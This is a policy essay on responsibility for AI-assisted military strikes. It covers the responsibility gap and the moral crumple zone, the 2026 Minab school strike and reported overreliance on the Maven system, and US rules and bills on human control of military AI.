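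A Chinese officer could make the same argument, quoting Stanley's testimony about timelines of seconds, or his claim that AI had proved itself in Iran, to show that the Americans are automating war and that China must catch up. Feldstein expects the example of the United States and Israel to push their competitors towards AI-enabled weapons of their own. McAuliffe wants the United States, China, Russia and Iran to start serious discussions before that goes further. She admits this would be difficult because they would have to share information about what their systems do.

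## Who is responsible for a decision shaped by AI

People who ask who is responsible for a bad strike may want to know who caused the deaths, who is legally liable, who deserves blame, or who has to explain what happened. These questions can have different answers. An analyst who copies a wrong location from a database he had good reason to trust helps cause the deaths but may deserve no blame. An officer who ignores a warning deserves some blame even if the target turns out, by luck, to be a real missile site. A government may owe compensation although none of its officials committed a crime. A commander whose staff did everything right must still explain to investigators why civilians died.

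Software can contribute to a death, but it cannot stand trial or pay compensation, so liability and blame fall on people and institutions, or on nobody.

### When states and commanders are liable

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If they break a rule that binds the state, the state owes reparation, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. One such rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. An honest mistake after proper checks may not breach this rule, but one caused by poor checks probably does. A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software, because its own forces chose to use it.

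Criminal liability is personal, so a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person took part in the act with the state of mind the crime requires. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough for a wilful attack on civilians. Many lawyers think the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's governing treaty, requires more, and the United States has not joined that court. On either view, negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is not enough for this crime.

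A country's own military law can reach further than international criminal law. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, covers neglect of duty. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) described it as a more realistic basis than the Rome Statute for charges over the school strike in Iran, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it.

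Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Yugoslavia tribunal read "should have known" to mean that the commander had information that gave him reason to investigate, such as unread reports of prisoners being shot. The Rome Statute's wording is broader and may also cover a commander who received no reports because he never required any.

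This doctrine does not fit AI well. A program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a software fault that nobody noticed does not make the commander criminally liable. But if officers recklessly approve targets without reading the files, and their commander knows and does nothing, the commander could be liable for their crimes, whether the files came from software or clerks.

Armed forces also use a broader idea of responsibility, in which commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do. A ship's captain can lose command after a collision that happens while he is asleep. A commander could similarly lose a post over a bad AI-assisted strike without a trial or proof of recklessness.

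### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn could leave nobody responsible for some of their actions. His argument, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
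3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap, and he did not think giving them up was realistic.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who that could be when a fully autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes do this, and the more it decides for itself, the less they determine its choices. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target. The weapon itself can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that using such weapons would therefore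 be wrong.

Matthias's first premise seems too strong, because we often hold people responsible for harm that they could not predict in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even though they could not know whom it would bite. Sparrow considered a military version of this reply, in which commanders might accept responsibility for autonomous weapons as they do for artillery shells that sometimes land in the wrong place. He thought this became unfair once the weapon was choosing its own targets. It is hard to see why it would be unfair if the commander knew how often the weapon chose badly and used it anyway.

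Sparrow's starting premise is also open to doubt. If a bomb goes astray because of a crack in the metal that no inspection could have found, people die and perhaps nobody is to blame. Most people would call that a terrible accident, but they would not conclude that the war was unjust.

### Software that only recommends

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act on their own. Decision-support systems such as the DASH tools instead produce a plan, which a person then approves or rejects. Because that person could have rejected the plan, in theory there is no gap in responsibility.

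However, control also requires knowledge. An officer who cannot see that a program ignored the weather, and has no time to check, has little control over that part of the plan. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that software which filters and ranks information partly determines the decision before anyone makes it. They write that as systems become more autonomous, human authority matters more in design and authorisation than at the moment of action. They expect authority to be spread across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who answers for the result.

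They describe a situation in which several people each had some control, and the difficulty is finding out how much. This differs slightly from Matthias's gap, in which nobody had enough control. Just Security makes the same point about the law, which still holds people responsible for military operations whether or not they use AI. But working out who was responsible becomes much harder when bad data, a faulty output and poor supervision all contribute to a death.

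The usual reply to the gap argument is that the commander who chose to rely on the tool is responsible. The commander knew its limits or could have asked about them, and if nobody could say what they were, using it on people was reckless. The same goes for the officials who tested the tool and sent it to the field. This reply is convincing for faults that a competent person would look for, such as a program that ignores cloud cover, but less so when a tool passes thorough tests and then fails in a way nobody had thought of. After the first such failure, though, anyone who uses the tool without a repair or a warning is taking a known risk.

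The reply also assumes that the commander had a choice. If the Pentagon requires a headquarters to use an AI system and gives it too few staff to work without one, much of the responsibility belongs with the officials who made those decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to approve every strike means there is always somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the institutions behind it.

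One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but the operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

A planner approving AI recommendations could be in a similar position. The planner's name is on the approval, but months earlier, people not named in the file may have set conditions that made a mistake likely, such as the number of plans to review per shift.

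Elish's argument should not excuse everyone who works with a machine. An officer who had the time, training and evidence to see that a plan was bad, and approved it anyway, deserves blame. It also matters whether officers can reject a plan without harming their careers. Blame can also move the other way, from people to software. The player at the Army War College who defended Donovan's unworkable plan used the software as an excuse for the team's failure to check it.

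### A plan that ignored the weather

Suppose a DASH-style tool recommends an infrared-guided weapon against a missile launcher beside a road. The tool does not account for cloud, which is thick and low that day. A planner 14 hours into a shift looks at the plan for 40 seconds and approves it as sound. The commander relies on that approval and orders the strike. The weapon cannot detect the launcher until just before impact, locks on to a warm bus instead and kills six civilians.

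All four people in the table below helped cause these deaths, as did the program. How much blame each deserves depends on facts that cannot be learned from the wreckage.

| Role | Answers for | More to blame if | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leaving out cloud, and telling users about known limits | The company knew about the fault and kept quiet | Design documents, fault reports, warnings sent to the military |
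| Tester | Testing in conditions like those of real use | Every test assumed clear skies | Test plans, scores by type of weather, the decision to field the tool |
| Planner | Checking the plan as well as time and training allowed | The planner dismissed a weather alert | Training file, screen log, the data on display |
| Commander | Choosing to use the tool, setting shifts and pace, ordering the strike | Earlier failures in cloud had reached headquarters | Duty roster, orders, earlier incident reports |

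Suppose the developer did disclose the fault in a manual, and the testers read it and told headquarters, but headquarters never told the planner. Headquarters would then bear most of the blame. If the planner had seen the warning in training that week, the planner would bear some of it too.

A commander can be to blame for overworking a planner even if fatigue probably did not cause the deaths that followed. Suppose a rested planner would catch 50 percent of such faults and an exhausted one only 10 percent. Out of 100 faulty plans, the exhausted planner would miss 90, and a rested one would have caught about 40 of those. The chance that rest would have prevented this strike is therefore about 44 percent (40 ÷ 90), so the six people would probably have died anyway. The commander is still to blame for the 14-hour shift because it made a fatal mistake much more likely, but a court might find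 that the shift did not cause these deaths.

Investigators can't reach any of these conclusions without records. They need the version of the program that was running that day, because an update may have removed the fault. They also need the data it received, every option it displayed and any alerts the planner closed. If the tool uses a language model, they need the saved output, since the same request can produce a different answer the next time.

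The choice of what to record can create a crumple zone. Software can easily log each of the planner's clicks to the second, but it won't log a meeting at which officials decided to skip the bad-weather tests to meet a deadline. An inquiry that relies on the log will have detailed evidence of the planner's mistakes and almost none of the officials' decisions. To prevent this, the military would have to keep equally good records of decisions to buy, test and field a tool, including the names of those who made them. Just Security notes that much of this material is classified, which adds to the difficulty.

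### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Fifteen of them were six years old. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The UN mission said two missiles hit the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three struck the compound.

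The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the same base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. Torpey (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as a military facility.

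One American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the targeting database and its successor, and The Decoder reports that the switch between them was late.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts.

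If they are right, the warnings matter a great deal legally, because they suggest that somebody knew about the risk and accepted it. But a warning that many records are old is less specific than a warning that a particular building is a school. A general warning should count for more in a larger attack. If only 1 percent of the records behind 1,000 targets were out of date, about ten targets would be wrong. A commander who skipped the checks would not know which ten, but could be almost certain that some of the targets were no longer military.

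Fewer people than before were available to catch the mistake. Torpey reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and that such teams across the department had lost about 90 percent of their staff. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### The investigation and the UN's finding

An initial military inquiry had found by March 5 that US forces were probably responsible for the strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), published in July. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the process had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and required further investigation. On May 19 Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with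 an American missile. Rona wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had yet to accept blame directly.

Senators asked in July for the findings within a week and did not get them. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on October 15 that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. On October 23 the inquiry was still unpublished, with no release date announced, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

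The UN mission published its own conclusions in September, after writing to Washington three times without a reply. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, the mission regarded the failure to update the databases and confirm the target as more than negligence. It believed the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

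Anzalone (2026) wrote in *UN Report* that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at this building rather than at the base next door, but not that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also much lower than the one a criminal court would apply, and its finding is about a state and does not identify an officer who could be put on trial.

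Lawyers had been arguing over the same point since March. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be a violation by the United States even if no individual committed a crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argued that the attack might still be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. A reply in Just Security to another group of critics stressed that there was no sign the United States meant to attack a school. Lack of intent is a good answer to a charge of murder, but it is weak against a charge of recklessness, for which the main evidence would be what officers knew about the age of their data.

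### Did AI cause it?

Officials whom Bloomberg did not name described an unreleased review of the strike, but there is no public finding that AI caused it. According to Torpey, the Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, still carrying its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. The officials said that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and that some users expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. They listed this overreliance alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery.

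These claims are serious, but they do not establish that the school would have survived without Maven. The false label came from a database that people had failed to correct for years, and a staff working from a printed list would have started with the same label. Slower work might have given someone time to look at a recent image, or the staff might have spent the extra hours on other targets. To blame the software, investigators would need evidence of what a staff without it would have done. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly.

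Attempts to clear AI of blame also go too far. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people for the error. It reported that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last day or two, and that they had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new images with old ones. This explains how people could have missed the school, but it doesn't rule out that a recommendation from Maven made them less inclined to look.

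David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very probably right, but a person makes the final decision in almost any strike in which the staff uses decision-support software, and that person's approval does not show what influenced it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This may settle who is liable for a wrong record, but a program can still pass on the mistake and make it more persuasive. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and they have reportedly caught some already.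 The features suggest that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir was negligent to omit it. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs.

Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared the target list with a public map might well have found the school, so AI may have mattered in Minab partly because nobody used it for that check.

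The reports by CNN and Bloomberg also point to different mistakes. If the platform displayed an alert about old intelligence and officers dismissed it, they overruled a correct warning, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The blame would then fall mainly on whoever decided to skip the checks. If Maven displayed no alert and users took this to mean that the record was sound, they made a typical error of omission, and more of the blame would belong to those who trained them and those who fielded the system. Both could have happened, in different offices or on different software, since CNN's sources did not necessarily mean Maven when they described the target-development platform.

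According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said in March that Maven had not only ranked targets in this war but also generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The DASH-3 tools did similar work. No public evidence connects this use of Maven with the error at Minab, where even a perfectly planned attack would have hit a school.

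The Pentagon probably has most of the records that would settle these points. The site's database entry should show who last reviewed it and when. Maven's logs could show whether an alert appeared and who closed it, and earlier drafts of the target list would show whether planners had chosen the site before the software recommended it. Messages between commanders and their staff might reveal who decided there was no time to recheck the old records.

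## Rules on human control in the United States

After a strike like the one in Minab, records can show who made which decision. Rules on human control apply earlier, when an armed force designs, tests and uses its systems. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which barely covers software that writes plans for people. In 2026 both chambers of Congress worked on legislation that would go further, but Congress does not appear to have enacted any of it by early December.

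### In, on and out of the loop

A warship's automatic anti-drone gun can illustrate three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the gun tracks a drone but fires only after a sailor approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun chooses drones and fires by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in, as could happen if jamming cut the link to an uncrewed ship while its gun was switched on.

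The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), says the standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate by itself. A captain who checks that no airliners are nearby before switching the ship's gun to automatic could therefore meet the standard. Because the standard says "appropriate", the Pentagon can require more judgment in a crowded strait than in the open ocean. But the phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes, so a breach would be hard to prove.

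Campaigners against autonomous weapons often use the phrase "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person has enough time, information and power to change what happens. A sailor who gets half a second to approve each shot is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A captain who switches the ship's gun to automatic may have it if they know how the gun behaves and can turn it off when an airliner appears.

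### A tool that ranks the only options a commander sees

David Deptula's distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it is easy to apply to the ship's gun but harder to apply to planning. Suppose a tool generates 300 courses of action, about as many as two of the DASH-2 tools did per problem, and shows the commander the best three. The commander studies them carefully and picks the second. This would usually count as support, because a person made the final choice.

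But the tool has already discarded 297 options. If it gives a lot of weight to saving fuel, all three remaining options may send the aircraft over the same town. A commander who would have used more fuel to avoid the town never learns that this was possible. Whoever set the weights therefore controls which three options the commander can choose from.

Software could reduce this problem by summarising the discarded options and letting the commander change the weights. An inspector could rerun the planning task with different weights. If the list of options changed completely, and the commander had not known about the weights, the tool would have controlled an important part of the decision.

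The test Deptula described to Task & Purpose is whether people keep "appropriate human judgment" when their side uses force. That test could apply to this tool, but a rule that covered only who gave the final approval would not.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," whether caused by coding errors, cyberattacks or people misunderstanding the machine. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the current version took effect in January 2023 and set up a working group to help senior officials review new weapons.

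The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, like a missile that homes in on a ship the crew has chosen. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

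Autonomous weapons also usually need two rounds of senior approval. According to Basumallik and colleagues, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but under last year's defense act the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days and give an unclassified reason.

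The directive does not ban "killer robots," though many people assume it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments on automation bias, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." The directive's categories are also harder to apply than they look. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses weapons that can act autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous.

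A planning tool like those in DASH largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. If a crew flies a route proposed by a DASH-3 tool and drops a guided bomb on a target that someone chose earlier, the directive covers the design of the bomb. It does not require senior officials to review the software that recommended the bomb, the route, the timing or the supporting aircraft.

The Pentagon's treatment of planning software could change even if the code stayed the same. If the Air Force connected armed drones to a tool that chooses targets, and the drones attacked as soon as they received a plan, the software and drones together would be selecting and attacking targets without a person. The Pentagon could then hardly keep treating the tool as an aid to planners.

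Some rules do apply to planning tools. The law of war covers any strike, and last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to create, by June 2027, a framework for assessing its AI models and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, which would almost certainly include Maven. Tools that the military uses only for research or testing are exempt, so the DASH prototypes would not count. Congress left the Pentagon to set the performance standards.

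### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth issued an AI strategy on January 9, 2026, four days after the Air Force released the DASH-3 results. Officials must have started writing it before the release, and nothing suggests that DASH-3 prompted it. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

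The DASH results could support either side of that trade-off. One tool did very well after two weeks of work, which makes long delays look wasteful. But General Claude attributed the faulty plans in DASH-2 to the same short schedule.

The strategy also called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use," the Arms Control Association reported. That put the Pentagon at odds with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon rejected the proposed safeguards, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security.

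The Pentagon was reasonably worried about letting a company that nobody elected decide how the country fights, and about relying on a supplier that could switch off its software during a war. But a company can have good grounds for refusing to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The military could decline the company's terms and buy from someone else, which is a much milder step than calling the company a security risk.

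Anthropic's proposed limits would have made little difference to planners. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to rank targets or draft courses of action for an officer to approve. Claude was reportedly helping with such work in the Iran war.

### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, says it urges closer work with AI companies, provided they comply with the Pentagon's demands. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

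The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

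The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version seems to still be in force. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

### The House proposal to cover planning

The House of Representatives has proposed bringing planning tools under the Pentagon's policy. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a June article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change." He said the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance" for it.

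The draft that the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published in May would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related guidance. The new policy would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft names "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation." Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and estimating its effect, which is the kind of work the DASH-2 tools did. The DASH-3 tools did operational planning, so the policy would cover the work of both sets of tools.

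In arguing for the change, Clark said that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because people with different expertise examine the same plan. AI may consider the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision. This worry seems stronger for some tasks than for others. An officer can check whether a route leaves enough fuel without knowing how the software found it, but a ranking of 1,000 targets is much harder to check that way.

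The House draft leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon, which would sort systems into categories and decide how much testing, training and oversight each category needs. The rules for overriding a system must be "realistic and combat-effective," which a defense secretary who values speed could read as permission for very light rules. The Pentagon could also keep using its existing tools while it wrote the policy. Perhaps the most useful provision would require the Pentagon to give Congress a list, twice a year until the end of 2032, of the systems and uses it had approved, restricted or suspended. Congress has no such list of planning tools.

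Another section of the same draft sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. If both sections became law on the same day, planners could use a new model for 11 months before the policy on planning tools was due.

### Six Senate bills

In May and June, senators introduced six bills on military AI. The table follows Just Security's comparison of them.

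| Sponsors | Human authority | Training | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI systems by how much human judgement they need | Users must understand the system | Throughout a system's life | Monitoring after fielding |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for each attack or class of attacks | Realistic training; users check that outputs are lawful | In settings with a realistic civilian presence | A store of incidents and failures |
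| Slotkin | No lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, unless waived | No general requirement | Error rate no higher than people's, as a condition for a waiver | No general requirement |
| Gillibrand | A person reviews uncertain or unusual outputs | Users must understand the system | Throughout a system's life | Documents and audits for high-consequence uses |
| Kelly | Commanders can supervise and understand the weapon | Specialised training in working with machines | Test features that help people oversee the system | Records of targeting decisions |
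| Kelly and Cotton | Not its subject | Study which skills people may lose | Study how AI affects people's performance | Not its subject |

Schiff's rule that a commander must answer for each attack would address part of the responsibility gap by making it harder for everyone to blame the software. It could also create a moral crumple zone, in which the commander takes the blame for officials who skipped the bad-weather tests.

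Gillibrand's requirement that a person review uncertain outputs would work well when software can detect uncertainty in its outputs. It would miss a fault like the program's failure to account for cloud. Schiff's tests might reveal that fault first, but only if someone ran them in bad weather.

Kelly and Cotton's bill may be the most relevant to planners, though it does not restrict any weapon. It would have the Pentagon determine when AI improves people's abilities and when it weakens them, and identify the jobs where this matters most. An annual exercise in which officers plan without AI could supply much of the evidence needed.

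Just Security notes that none of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs. The bills also focus on autonomous weapons and the decision to use force. Most of their safeguards may not apply to AI that nominates a target weeks earlier, even though a mistake at that stage could mislead everyone who handles the file afterwards.

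### DASH-3 and Slotkin's error-rate test

Slotkin's bill contains the only numerical comparison between people and machines. It would ban lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but would have to show that the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained people doing similar work. The test would not apply to the DASH tools, which cannot fire weapons. How they would perform on it is still relevant, because the same comparison appeals to many people who want to give AI more authority.

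On the published figures, the best DASH-3 tool would pass easily. About 3 percent of its courses of action failed the Air Force's standard, compared with 52 percent of those produced by people. The other tools might not pass, but their scores are not public. A critic could argue that the people in DASH-3 do not count as trained operators for this purpose, because they were working outside their normal training.

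A bigger difficulty is that some errors do more harm than others. If a plan leaves an aircraft short of fuel, somebody will probably notice before takeoff. Other errors could endanger civilians. Suppose people and software each write 100 plans. People write 52 bad ones, of which 2 percent, or about one plan, would endanger civilians. Software writes three bad ones, of which half, or 1.5 plans, would endanger civilians. The software would be more dangerous despite its far lower error rate. These proportions are invented, but the Air Force has published nothing about which kinds of error each side made.

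Counting only the dangerous errors would solve this problem, but such errors should be rare, so measuring their rate would take many trials. If trained crews attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 decisions, a machine would have to make about 3,000 decisions in a row without doing so to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Testers could run that many in a simulator, but they would then have to show that it included the clouds, decoys and outdated records that cause mistakes in a real war.

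The Senate committee's defence bill includes Slotkin's ban but omits the waiver and its error-rate test. Under the bill, even a machine that made fewer mistakes than people would have to be used with appropriate human judgement. People who agree with Frank Kendall that the better decision-maker should decide would consider this a mistake, but it would be welcome to those who think that only a person may choose whom to kill.

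### The defence authorization act for fiscal 2027

The bills' best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defence policy and authorise spending. The fiscal 2027 act does not appear to have been finalised as of early December 2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On July 14 a motion to begin debate on it in the full Senate failed by receiving 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 such motions generally need (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it in protest at the administration's handling of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026), so the vote is a poor measure of support for the AI provisions. The House passed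 its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in mid-October. Negotiators normally merge the two versions, and both chambers then vote on the result in December or January.

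The Senate committee's text is the stricter one. It draws mostly on the Coons and Reed bill and covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to understand the context in which the system is operating and be able to supervise the use of force, intervene in it or end it. The Pentagon would have to train people to question and override AI outputs, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

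The House version may matter more for planners because it names operational planning, though it sets fewer firm requirements than the Senate version. A DASH-2 tool that matches weapons to targets would probably count as AI used in targeting under the Senate text. It is less clear that a DASH-3 tool would, since it works out the route and support after someone has chosen the target and the weapon. A final act could combine the House's scope with the Senate's requirements, or it could combine the Senate's narrower scope with the House's looser requirements.

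Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Senate committee's bill would also create a command for autonomous systems.

### The arguments over binding law

The best argument for a law is that the directive is easy to change. A president can order a new version in 90 days, and the deputy defense secretary can waive its reviews. A law would bind the next administration too, unless Congress repealed it. It would also settle some questions that the Pentagon and Anthropic tried to settle in a contract, where the public had no say. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, October 2026) called for robust guardrails in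 the act.

Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum," but he does not want controls that constrain it needlessly. He expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

Rules that delay revisions can also make software less safe. If every revision needed a month of review, so would a repair for the cloud fault, and headquarters would have to use the faulty version or go without the tool in the meantime. The House draft partly addresses this by calling for procedures to field software rapidly after a material change. Such a procedure might allow a revision to be used once it had passed a fixed set of tests, with a full review later. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a stricter law could expire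 after one or two years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

Others doubt that a law would change much, because a headquarters can satisfy a rule about human approval with a click. Witnesses at the September hearing shared this worry, and the evidence on automation bias supports it. A law could instead require evidence that review works, such as how long officers spent on each plan and how many planted errors they caught. The Senate text moves a little in this direction with its provisions on training and records. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would do the testing under the Senate text, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
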